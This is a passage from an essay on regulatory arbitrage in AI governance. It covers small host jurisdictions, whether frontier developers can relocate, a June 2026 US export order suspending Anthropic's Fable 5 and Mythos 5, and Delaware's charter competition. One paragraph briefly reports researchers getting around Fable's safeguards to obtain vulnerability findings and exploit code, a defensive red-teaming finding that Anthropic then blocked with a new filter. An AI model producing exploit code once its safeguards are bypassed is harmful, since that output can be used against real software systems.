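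In *Minister Arias-Vasquez Speech At The AI Summit*, Gibraltar's health and business minister cited a better precedent than online gambling: a telesurgery programme in which a surgeon in London operates by robot on a patient in Gibraltar's own hospital. The minister credited Gibraltar's small size, which lets institutions work together quickly, and said the government had not cut corners on regulation. Both telesurgery and gambling show that Gibraltar can move fast, but only telesurgery resembles Brandeis's laboratory, because the patient, the hospital and the voters are all local if an operation goes wrong. An online gambling licence puts most of the risk on people elsewhere.

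### Why variety can be worth having

Brandeis also based his argument on uncertainty. Some business leaders in 1932 wanted licensing like Oklahoma's for any industry with too much capacity. "Whether that view is sound nobody knows," Brandeis wrote in his dissent, and he cited aviation, which people had thought impossible until trial and error achieved it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, similarly treats the full consequences of advances in AI as fundamentally uncertain.

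Suppose five governments must each choose a rule for AI medical advice, and any given rule has a 60% chance of being bad. If all five adopt the same rule, they have a 60% chance of all having a bad one, and they have nothing to compare it with. If they adopt five different rules, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are bad is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, at least one government has found a good rule, which the rest can copy.

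On average, three in five governments start with a bad rule whether they all choose the same rule or different ones, so variety helps only if governments later learn from and copy one another. The rules also have to be really different. Five hosts that offer the same light rules on the advice of the same companies are testing only one approach.

The example also assumes that each bad rule harms only the people who live under it. If one bad rule anywhere harmed all five populations, a single shared rule would still have a 60% chance of doing so, but with five different rules the chance that at least one is bad would be 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The argument from ignorance therefore favours variety when harm stays local and a common minimum when it spreads.

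Frontier AI law already varies somewhat among American states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares the states' bills. Illinois requires the outside evaluations that California leaves optional, so other governments could learn from Illinois what these evaluations find and what they cost. CSIS calls the states laboratories, but it reports that the most demanding bills failed and more modest ones passed. That result is useful evidence about what legislators and companies will accept, but it doesn't show which law makes models safer.

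A large bloc can experiment too. The EU's AI Act sets common duties and also provides for national sandboxes, and *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a shift towards regulators who learn from experiments and adapt the rules. This weakens the claim that the world needs lenient small jurisdictions to learn. However, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) discusses the risk that national authorities will interpret the Act differently and firms will exploit the differences.

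### When a permissive regime counts as an experiment

Taken together, these arguments suggest five conditions that a permissive regime should meet before anyone calls it an experiment:

1. The people at risk live in the jurisdiction, where they have a say in its rules, or have knowingly agreed to take part.
2. The harm is contained, so that the host can stop the trial and repair most of the damage.
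3. Someone other than the firm measures the results against a comparison chosen in advance.
4. The host publishes failures as well as successes.
5. Other governments can copy the rule or reject it, and rejecting it includes keeping out products that the host has approved.

A hypothetical island hospital tests an AI system for spotting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two thousand patients agree to take part after a nurse explains the risks. The system reads every photograph first, and a specialist reads it again within two weeks, soon enough to treat nearly anyone the system missed. A university counts the errors on both sides under a plan it published before the trial. The hospital must release the results whatever they are, and no other country has to accept them. This trial meets all five conditions, and would do so even if the system missed a third of the cases. The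 island and everyone else would then have learned not to rely on it. A foreign regulator might reasonably ask whether the system would do as well on the regulator's own, more varied population, but it would have the island's data to start from.

In another hypothetical case, the same island licenses a chatbot that advises people in debt. It has 300,000 users, of whom 200 live on the island. The rest accepted terms of service that mention the island's law in the ninth paragraph. The firm reports user numbers and uptime to the regulator but treats complaints as confidential. A user in Poland follows the chatbot's advice to ignore a court letter and loses a flat. The user has never heard of the regulator, so they complain to the firm. Several countries have agreed to honour the island's licence, so they can't easily block the product. This regime fails every condition, but after two years the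 regulator could truthfully say that it had licensed a fast-growing company and received no complaints.

Real schemes usually fall somewhere in between. In Bermuda, a digital-asset firm can hold a licence to test a product, then a sandbox licence to expand it, and finally a full licence. This is a sensible way to contain harm, and Bermuda has extended the sandbox idea to all its regulated sectors. But Rees Davies (2026), in *Bermuda*, cites a licence granted to one participant as proof that a newer project on automated supervision has succeeded. Rees Davies is a partner in a Bermuda law firm, with much the same commercial interest as Hassans. The licence shows that the regulator was satisfied, but it doesn't measure the project's results. El Salvador's sandbox rules require firms to share their lessons with the agency, but failures reported this way are not necessarily published.

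### Why a host might hide its failures

Publication is probably the hardest condition to meet, because a host that lives partly on firms' fees has reason to keep failures quiet. An embarrassing report may drive away the firm involved and put off the next applicant. Close contact between firms and officials makes failures easier to hide. If bad proposals fail early in private meetings, as Hassans describes, the host learns from them but nobody outside those meetings does.

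Defenders of small hosts reply that these places must avoid scandals. A regulatory failure that a large country can survive may drive a whole industry out of a place that relies on its reputation. Arias-Vasquez told the summit that much of Gibraltar's economy rests on reputation and standards, and the territory's law reflects this. Macedo lists damage to Gibraltar's reputation among the risks that the prediction-market rules address. Gibraltar's financial regulator also has an objective concerning the territory's reputation, which the Government of Gibraltar's *Financial Services (Amendment No. 2) Bill 2024* (2024) proposed to amend.

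The reply is persuasive about preventing failures but less so about admitting them. Suppose a host loses 10 if it discloses a failure, and 50 if it hides the failure and someone else reveals it. The host does better by hiding the failure whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Concern for reputation therefore makes a host honest only where outsiders are fairly likely to find out, for instance because a university holds the data or a foreign regulator can inspect the firm.

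Whose opinion the host needs also matters. Firms may value an accommodating regulator, while larger states want a strict one. The same Gibraltar bill provided for access to the United Kingdom's financial market, which gives Gibraltar a strong reason to care what British officials think of its supervision. A host whose licensees can reach customers online without any other state's approval has less to fear from a poor reputation among regulators, and may even attract firms because of it.

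## The case that small jurisdictions have little pull on frontier developers

The race-to-the-bottom argument and the laboratory argument both depend on the assumption that an AI firm will move if another place offers it good enough terms. That is plausible for a start-up with twenty employees and rented servers. Sceptics doubt it for frontier developers, which need thousands of specialists, vast numbers of advanced chips, the electricity to run them, investors with tens of billions of dollars, and customers who can eventually pay for it all. El Salvador can offer such a company a favourable statute but very little of the labour, infrastructure, capital or demand it needs.

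### Where the developers and their computers are

No small jurisdiction is home to a leading AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google is about an hour's drive south. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London but belongs to the American parent. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are in Hangzhou and Beijing.

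Computing power is about as concentrated. Toma (2026) writes in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* that the United States controls roughly three-quarters of the world's frontier AI computing. Toma, a business consultant, gives no source for the figure, but it is close to a 2025 count of large chip clusters by the research group Epoch AI, which found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch's count covered only a minority of the world's clusters, so these shares are approximate. Toma also reports that American companies supply around 70% of Europe's cloud market, that private AI investment in the United States is nearly ten times the EU's, and that the country accounts for almost half of data centres' electricity use worldwide.

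Toma concludes that a company can move without moving the things it depends on. If Anthropic transferred its offices, staff and legal seat to Vienna, it would still rent computers from American cloud providers and need chips whose supply Washington can restrict. A government that wants leverage has to control only one input that the company cannot replace. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht similarly complains that Europeans who hope to attract Anthropic mostly picture a software company whose engineers could work just as well in Paris.

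Developers also have financial ties to their home country. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, had federal contracts and planned to list its shares in the United States. A company about to sell shares to American investors has good reason to avoid a long dispute with the federal government.

Frontier developers have customers all over the world. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue to help pay for training runs and data centres. That revenue gives the EU some influence over what they sell there, which a host jurisdiction with few customers of its own lacks.

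### Whether a government would let a developer go

A developer that could replace its chips, investors and staff might still need the US government's permission to leave. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes two powers that an American president could use to stop it. The Export Administration Regulations restrict what companies may send abroad, and moving controlled items out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, provided there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood thinks a frontier developer's departure would probably qualify. This second power could apply even if the company left its chips behind, since a move would almost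 certainly involve dealings with foreigners.

A commenter on an online copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argued that developers don't really have anywhere to go. The commenter considered the United States, China and the EU, and argued that any smaller country is already within a larger power's sphere of influence. A developer that moved to the Isle of Man to escape Washington would be relying on the island to resist American pressure.

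A government with legal powers over a company might not use them, and the company might not obey if it did. In June 2026 the American government did use one of its powers against Anthropic.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

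The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred every foreign national from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about ninety minutes to comply, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) recounts, and it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone. (Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, writes that only users outside the United States lost access, but Anthropic's statement says that all customers did.)

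Anthropic obeyed the order but publicly called it a mistake, arguing that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and public access to Fable returned the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models before release, faster reports of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

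The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the action the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

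The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from everywhere. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The harder problem was whether anyone had exported anything. A person using Fable over the internet sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

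These doubts concern only access to a model and would not help a developer that wanted to leave. The same essay accepts that a model's weights are probably "technology" in the legal sense, so taking them abroad would look much more like an export than answering a foreigner's question does. The emergency-powers route also has a weakness, because the statute exempts "informational materials", and models arguably qualify. A developer might eventually win that argument in court, but it would first have to get through the months before a ruling, and Anthropic lost its two newest products within hours.

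### Austria's letter

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, responded to the US curbs on 15 June by saying that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, went further in a letter that became public on 28 June, asking Virkkunen to explore the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic within the EU. He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values, but did not say how the company would move to the EU, as The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports.

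Anthropic did not immediately reply to a request for comment, and no later acceptance or refusal is publicly known. The closest it came to answering was on 14 July, when Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, appeared before a committee of the European Parliament. Greenberg said the company would keep cooperating with the American government on a sustainable framework, and welcomed its conversations with EU bodies. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* records no statement about relocating. The committee had asked for Anthropic's head of public policy, and one Dutch member took the substitution as proof that the company didn't care about Europe.

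The Decoder had thought the plan unrealistic from the start, partly because it expected the Trump administration to retaliate and partly because it considers Anthropic a deeply patriotic company. Some evidence supports the second reason. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS "we are patriotic Americans" during an earlier dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. However, a chief executive in such a dispute would have good reason to say this anyway.

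The June episode is strong evidence of how much power a home state has. Washington shut down a product worldwide in one evening, on a doubtful legal theory, and the company responded by working more closely with Washington. A licence from a small host could not have restored the service to that host's residents.

The Austrian case is much weaker evidence about what would attract a developer. Austria never made an offer that Anthropic could accept, and its letter became public only two days before the controls ended. Austria also wasn't offering lighter rules. A developer based in Vienna would be subject to the EU's AI Act, which is stricter than American federal law, and Pröll was promoting predictability. The ban lasted eighteen days, and a two-year ban might have led Anthropic to consider options that it had no reason to consider in that time.

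Britain made a more practical offer. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses, London's mayor invited the company to expand in the city (City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*), and officials worked on proposals for a larger office and a second stock listing there (Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*). In April Anthropic announced new London offices with room for 800 people. *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) reports a suggestion that this could be a political signal to Washington. The expansion gave Anthropic more staff abroad, but its headquarters stayed in San Francisco and the June order still applied.

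### Exits threatened and exits made

Developers have warned of departures more often than they have left. OpenAI talked in 2023 about leaving the EU but stayed. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California safety bill, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so Kwon's warning was never tested. California passed a milder law in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters or withdrawn its models from any of the three states because of these laws, and OpenAI eventually praised the laws.

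This is only weak evidence for the sceptics, because the laws require so little. They mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though Illinois also requires independent verification. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's valuation. Moving would also achieve little, because a state can apply such duties to any company that offers its models there. A developer that left San Francisco for Nevada would have to give up its Californian customers as well to be sure of escaping California's rules.

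Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year and would lose $4 billion, a tenth of one year's revenue, by moving abroad. If a disclosure law costs it $20 million a year, the move would take 200 years to pay for itself, so the developer stays. If a stricter law would instead cost it $20 billion by holding back its best research for a year, the same developer, with the same ties, would have a strong reason to go. Leaving would save five times what it cost, provided that it ended the duty to comply.

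Amodei has proposed a legal limit on AI improving itself, which is closer to the second kind of law. AI systems already do some of the research that produces their successors, so a developer under such a limit would fall behind unrestricted rivals. It might also be able to escape the limit by moving, whereas moving would not free it from a rule on sales. Research happens inside data centres and no customer has to see it, so a market state would have trouble finding out that a foreign developer had broken the limit. The home state would have strong reasons to use its export powers to stop the move. Nobody has observed such a contest, and the calm after three disclosure laws is little evidence of how it would go.

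### Offices in Singapore

Several developments suggest that frontier AI is more mobile than sceptics allow. Singapore has a small home market but has attracted most of the best-known companies. Ang (2026) reports in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that OpenAI opened a regional office there in 2024, committed 300 million Singapore dollars in May 2026, and announced its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States. Google DeepMind also has an applied laboratory there. Anthropic has advertised jobs in finance, product support and economic research, and the Chinese company Tencent has invested more.

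These offices mostly sell products and adapt them to customers' needs. The companies and founders Ang describes say they came for proximity to clients, good engineers and political stability. An American developer with an office in Singapore still has to follow all the American rules it did before, as well as Singapore's.

Manus, a company that makes AI agents and began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 to avoid Western regulatory scrutiny and reach foreign capital. That December it agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the companies to unwind the deal. Although Manus was legally Singaporean, Chinese authorities claimed jurisdiction because it still had operations in China. Manus is not a frontier developer, and it had far less to move than OpenAI or Alibaba would. If its home state could still reverse its sale, a larger company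 could hardly rely on relocating for protection.

### Computing sites in the Gulf

The Gulf is a harder case for the sceptics because it has attracted large computing sites, which ought to be the hardest part of the business to move. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build. Saudi Arabia has a similar venture, Humain. Both countries have small home markets compared with the computing they want to host, and they compete by offering energy, money and speed.

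Training in Abu Dhabi spares a developer American planning disputes and queues for grid connections, but the developer remains within Washington's reach. Both ventures depend on American chips, which they could buy only with the Commerce Department's approval. In November 2025 the department allowed each of them to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors or the equivalent. OpenAI also remains an American company wherever its computers are. Still, each large site abroad slightly weakens the argument from concentration, because once the chips, power supply and trained operators are in the Gulf, moving research there would cost much less than it would today.

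### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Without the developer having to move, a firm on an island with lenient rules can download the model, remove its safeguards and offer it to customers abroad, and the developer's home state cannot recall the published weights.

When Anthropic tested the vulnerabilities reported in the June episode, it found that several less capable models could identify them too, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, whose Kimi models people can download. An order like the one of 12 June works because Anthropic runs Fable on computers it controls and can switch it off, which nobody can do to every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

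The Decoder describes a proposal for European companies to run Chinese models on their own machines for this reason. According to the article, this probably wouldn't make them independent for long, because the developers could attach new licences to later versions or withhold the best ones. The approach is therefore limited to models already published, and developers' home states can also regulate the decision to publish. A lenient host jurisdiction could still matter a good deal for copies already in circulation, because the company looking for a place to operate is a small one with a few racks of servers and none of a frontier developer's ties.

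### AI workers who can move overnight

Sceptics argue partly that developers are tied to the places where their engineers live. Engineers have families, visas and mortgages, and a developer can't replace thousands of them quickly. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that this tie will loosen. Companies already move their legal seat when that is easy, as Tesla and SpaceX did when they reincorporated in Texas. As AI agents do more of the work, firms can move more of their labour too, by shifting it between data centres. Governments would then compete much harder for firms, which would have fewer reasons to stay.

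The magazine accepts that practical know-how, specialised equipment and the difficulty of building new laboratories will keep some work where it is, and it gives no precise forecast. A frontier developer that replaces engineers with AI agents needs more chips and electricity to run them, so it depends less on people and more on computing. That would help the Gulf states far more than the Isle of Man, and it would leave Washington's control over chips as important as ever.

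The moves differ a good deal in what they escape:

| Move | Rules it can escape | Rules that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an office in Singapore | None | Home, host and market rules |
| Moving the legal seat | Home company law and duties that depend on the seat | Home rules that follow staff, operations or technology, and market rules |
| Training in the Gulf | Home planning and energy rules, and duties limited to training on home soil | Export licences for chips, home rules on the company, and market rules |
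| Publishing a model's weights | In practice, any later order to restrict access or withdraw the model | Home rules on whether to publish, and market rules on firms that sell services built on it |
| Replacing staff with AI agents abroad | Home labour rules, and perhaps limits on research at home | Export controls on chips and weights, home rules on the company, and market rules |

### Where the three views disagree

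The sceptics have a good case about whole companies under today's light rules, a weaker one about computing sites, and almost none about published models. The three views differ on the six questions that determine whether any of this threatens safety.

1. **Does competition lower the quality of the rules?** People who fear a race to the bottom expect hosts to cut protections that firms dislike. Defenders of small jurisdictions expect them to compete on speed and expertise as well, which could leave the law better than before. Sceptics expect little change for companies that cannot easily move.
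2. **Who bears the harm?** It may fall on the host's own voters or mostly on people abroad.
3. **Can small regulators cope?** Defenders point to their close contact with firms, and critics to their lack of staff.
4. **Do other governments learn from the results?** They can do so only if hosts publish their failures.
5. **Does the harm stay local?** This is most doubtful for tests of models with an internet connection.
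6. **Can large states respond?** Sceptics think that control over chips, companies and markets lets large states stop any arbitrage that matters. The other two views give more weight to how slowly governments act, and to the chance that a large state will prefer the lenient rule.

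## What corporate-charter competition did to the quality of the law

American states have competed for corporate charters for more than a century, so charters offer the longest test of whether competition between jurisdictions lowers the quality of the rules. A charter creates a company under one state's law. A manufacturer whose factories, offices and customers are all in Ohio can get its charter from Delaware by filing papers there, naming a local agent and paying a yearly tax.

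A company's choice of where to incorporate determines how it resolves disputes between its directors and shareholders "and nothing else", as Kahan and Kamar (2002) put it in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*. A manufacturer that operates in Ohio but incorporates in another state must still follow Ohio's rules on pollution and factory safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have Delaware charters. Delaware has only about a million residents, so these frontier developers have already picked a small jurisdiction as their legal seat.

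### How Delaware took the business from New Jersey

In the 1890s New Jersey led the market for corporate charters because it let one company own shares in others, which the big industrial trusts needed. Delaware copied the law in 1899 and charged less. In February 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, signed seven antitrust laws that made the state's charters much less useful to companies that wanted to buy up competitors. Companies turned to Delaware and stayed even after New Jersey repealed most of the laws. The *Francis G. Pileggi Distinguished Lecture in Law* (2007) treats New Jersey's fall as the one serious case of competition between states, and describes it as a rapid move by companies to a new leading state.

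New Jersey lost its lead by trying to protect customers and competitors, who had no say in where a company got its charter. People fear a similar outcome for AI. The Clayton Act of 1914 then restricted anticompetitive share purchases by companies from every state, so a company's choice of charter mattered much less to antitrust.

Delaware now earns a great deal from registering companies. DEFAC's *Background Detail for the Preparation of the June 2026 General Fund Revenue* (2026), from the state's forecasting council, puts net corporate franchise tax at $1,316 million for the fiscal year ending June 2026. Limited liability companies and partnerships add $575 million, bringing the total to roughly $1,800 per resident. These charges made up 26.6% of the state's net revenue, according to Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), a column by Justin Fox.

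### Whether investors punish bad law

William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, made the classic case against Delaware in 1974. He argued that managers choose where a company incorporates and Delaware wants the fees, so its legislators and judges favour managers over shareholders, and other states loosen their own laws to keep up. Cary called this a race for the bottom and wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies.

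Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked the share price. Suppose a founder plans to sell a million shares, each worth $100 under a law that protects investors well. Under a laxer law, buyers expect managers to take $10 a share for themselves, so they pay only $90. The founder would collect $10 million less under the laxer law, so he has a good reason to choose the stricter state. The buyers lose nothing on average, because they paid less for the shares. *What Europe Can Learn from the Law Economics of Delaware SB 21* (2026) similarly explains that a company's cost of capital rises once investors anticipate that insiders will take value from them. A low share price also attracts buyers who may replace the managers.

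Roberta Romano explained in 1985 why companies might trust Delaware in particular. A company that picks a state risks that the state will later change its law. Delaware depends so heavily on charter revenue that changing its law to companies' disadvantage would hurt it badly. Newsday quotes Romano's statement that this dependence "precommits the state to not welching on its corporate customers".

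Lucian Bebchuk accepted in 1992 that share prices discourage many bad rules, but argued that they fail to do so where managers' interests diverge sharply from investors', or where the rule affects outsiders. The founder in the example still had to sell shares after choosing the state. Suppose instead that the shares are already public, and the founder owns a tenth of them but controls most of the votes. The founder moves the company to a state whose law allows insiders to take $8 million more, and the shares' combined value falls by $10 million. The founder loses $1 million on the shares but gains $8 million, so the move is profitable for the founder even though the share price fully reflects the change in law. Takeover rules raise a similar problem, because managers who might lose their jobs want defences that shareholders may not want. When a rule harms creditors or the public, the share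 price may not fall at all.

Bebchuk's argument holds even if investors are well informed, as long as the person who chooses the law can gain from a choice that lowers the share price.

### What the share-price studies found

If Winter was right, companies chartered in Delaware should be worth more than similar companies chartered elsewhere. Daines (2001) tested this in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* using Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Daines found that Delaware companies were worth significantly more, after allowing for size, profitability, industry, investment opportunities and managers' shareholdings. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which fits Winter's account.

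In *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, Subramanian (2004) refined the method and added later years. He found that small Delaware companies were worth more than small companies elsewhere from 1991 to 1996, but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no Delaware advantage in any year from 1991 to 2002.

An earlier draft, Subramanian (2002), estimated the premium at 2–3% for 1991–1996 and suggested two reasons why it vanished. Delaware may have strengthened boards' power to refuse hostile bids in the mid-1990s, making its law more like that of other states. Companies also began to pay managers more in shares, which may have partly substituted for takeover law.

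Even the early premium doesn't show that Delaware law made companies more valuable, because companies choose where to incorporate. A well-run company may choose Delaware because its managers have little to fear from expert judges, and it would have been worth more wherever it incorporated. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?* (2018) reasons that if better companies tend to choose Delaware, the measured premium is the most that the state's legal institutions could contribute. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) adds that most of these studies record only whether a company has a Delaware charter, so they don't test any particular rule. Daines applied statistical corrections for companies' choice of state and still found a premium. But Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell concluded in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in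 Corporate Law?* that the correlation was not robust and did not establish cause.

Delaware also has specialist judges and a very large body of past decisions, and both could raise a company's value even if competition were making the statutes worse.

Studies of which laws companies choose have also produced conflicting results. Bebchuk and colleagues cite work showing that states with more laws against takeovers attract charters more successfully, which supports Cary's view. In *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, Eldar and Magnolfi studied companies' decisions between 1995 and 2013 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that most companies dislike laws that shield managers, and that small companies account for Nevada's rise as a rival to Delaware. Their model takes into account companies' tendency to stay where they are, so it is probably the better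 guide to what companies want.

Nevada is the closest thing to a test of very lax law, since in 2001 it exempted directors and officers from much of their liability. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (Eldar 2017) found no convincing evidence that a Nevada charter lowered share prices, and one earlier study even found that Nevada companies had a higher Tobin's Q than others. The selection problem applies here too, because a small company that can't afford lawsuits may be better off under a law that would be harmful at Tesla.

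### Few rivals, and a federal government above them

States may not have competed much for corporate charters. Kahan and Kamar found that no state except Delaware stands to gain meaningful tax revenue or legal business from chartering companies. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2002) similarly concluded in *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk* that Delaware's dominance was much stronger, and the threat from other states much weaker, than scholars had recognised. If so, Delaware's law is poor evidence of whether competition makes rules better or worse, because Delaware has faced very little of it.

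Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argued that Delaware's main competitor is the federal government. When an issue is big enough, the federal government takes it over or threatens to, and people in Delaware know this. Congress did so in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and set federal rules for matters such as audit committees. Romano (2005), in *Is Regulatory Competition a Problem or Irrelevant for Corporate Governance?*, argued against the sceptics that competition between states had mostly worked well.

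If Romano is right, a competing jurisdiction can keep its standards up because its customers want it to. But if Roe is right, Delaware behaves tolerably because the federal government can overrule it, and no government has that power over El Salvador and Germany. The share-price studies cannot separate these explanations, since Delaware was under federal pressure throughout. In *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, Kahan (2023) still lists as a matter of debate whether companies that can choose freely pick the rules best for shareholders.

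### The moves to Texas and Nevada

Delaware has faced more active rivals since January 2024, when its specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Tesla moved its charter to Texas. Dell and Coinbase later did the same, and ExxonMobil moved its charter there from New Jersey.

Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) tracks the moves of large public companies. Delaware gained a net four companies in 2022 and 2023, then lost a net 11 between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025. By 1 July 2026 the count had reached 33 departures and 5 arrivals. These losses are noticeable but small for a state that charters most large American companies. Delaware's share of new stock market listings fell to 77% in 2025 and recovered to 87% in the first half of 2026. Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026) gives a much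 lower figure for 2025, 61.8%, probably because Analysis Group leaves out small companies and shell companies. SpaceX, the largest listing of 2026, had a Texas charter.

Texas offers managers considerable protection from shareholders. ISS's *The U.S. Reincorporation Race* explains that a 2025 law lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of as much as 3% of the shares, for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf (a derivative lawsuit). At SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation when it listed, a 3% stake would cost about $53 billion.

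Companies give several reasons for moving, and some have little to do with weaker law. *The State of US Reincorporations*, by Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, examined 16 proposals by existing companies to change their state of incorporation in the second half of 2025. The proposals cited the legal environment in 81% of cases, Delaware's taxes and fees in half, and the risk of lawsuits in 38%. Shareholders usually approved such moves, with average support of 86%, but they defeated four proposals, all for moves to Nevada.

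Winter would expect this kind of discipline from shareholders, but they have much less power when one person controls the votes. Coinbase's controlling shareholder approved its move by written consent, without a meeting. SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) recounts how TripAdvisor's controller, with about 43% of the votes, carried a 2023 vote to move to Nevada with hardly any support from other shareholders. Bebchuk's argument predicts this pattern.

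SMU Corporate Governance Initiative also measured how share prices responded when 47 companies announced a move. The average change was −0.22%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the sample could reliably detect only effects of about 1.1% or more, and effects in this literature are typically 0.2–0.5%. The researchers also had yet to check many of the announcement dates. The result therefore rules out little beyond a large penalty for the average move.

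Recent events in Texas support Romano's point about commitment. In November 2026 voters replaced all three judges on the appeals court that hears business cases, and elected a governor from the other party who will choose the business court's judges in 2028. Newsday notes that Texas probably earns a tiny share of its budget from charters, so it has no comparable financial reason to keep the law steady. Texas has courted companies anyway, which is evidence against the view that states with little revenue to gain won't compete.

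### Delaware's response

Delaware responded with Senate Bill 21, which legislators proposed and enacted within weeks in early 2025. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that many people saw it as an effort to win back companies considering a move. State officials stressed the need to protect franchise revenue, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for the state.

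SB 21 made it easier for a controlling shareholder to do business with the company. Suppose a founder who controls a company wants to sell it a warehouse. Previously, a court could examine whether the deal was fair unless both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it. Under the bill, either approval is enough, except when the controller is buying out the other shareholders. Khoo and Tallarita (2025) describe three more changes in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*. Nobody with less than a third of the votes now counts as a controlling shareholder, plaintiffs find it harder to challenge a director's independence, and shareholders have narrower rights to inspect company records.

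SB 21 also applied to most past transactions. Thomas Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controlling shareholder. He argued that the law unconstitutionally cut back the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out existing claims, as Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* explains. Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, including its retroactive reach, on 27 February 2026, as Perla, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*. Retroactivity matters to the economic argument because investors who bought under the old law had already paid for protections that the state then removed.

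Khoo and Tallarita estimated what those protections were worth. They compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest from other states around 18 February 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public. Delaware companies did 1.4% worse on average, a loss they estimate at about $700 billion. The losses were larger where insiders had more power. Companies with a shareholder holding more than 15% of the votes fell 1.5% further than other Delaware companies, and those with two classes of shares fell 2.3% further than those with one. Share prices had barely reacted a few months earlier, when Delaware's Supreme Court reaffirmed the stricter rule.

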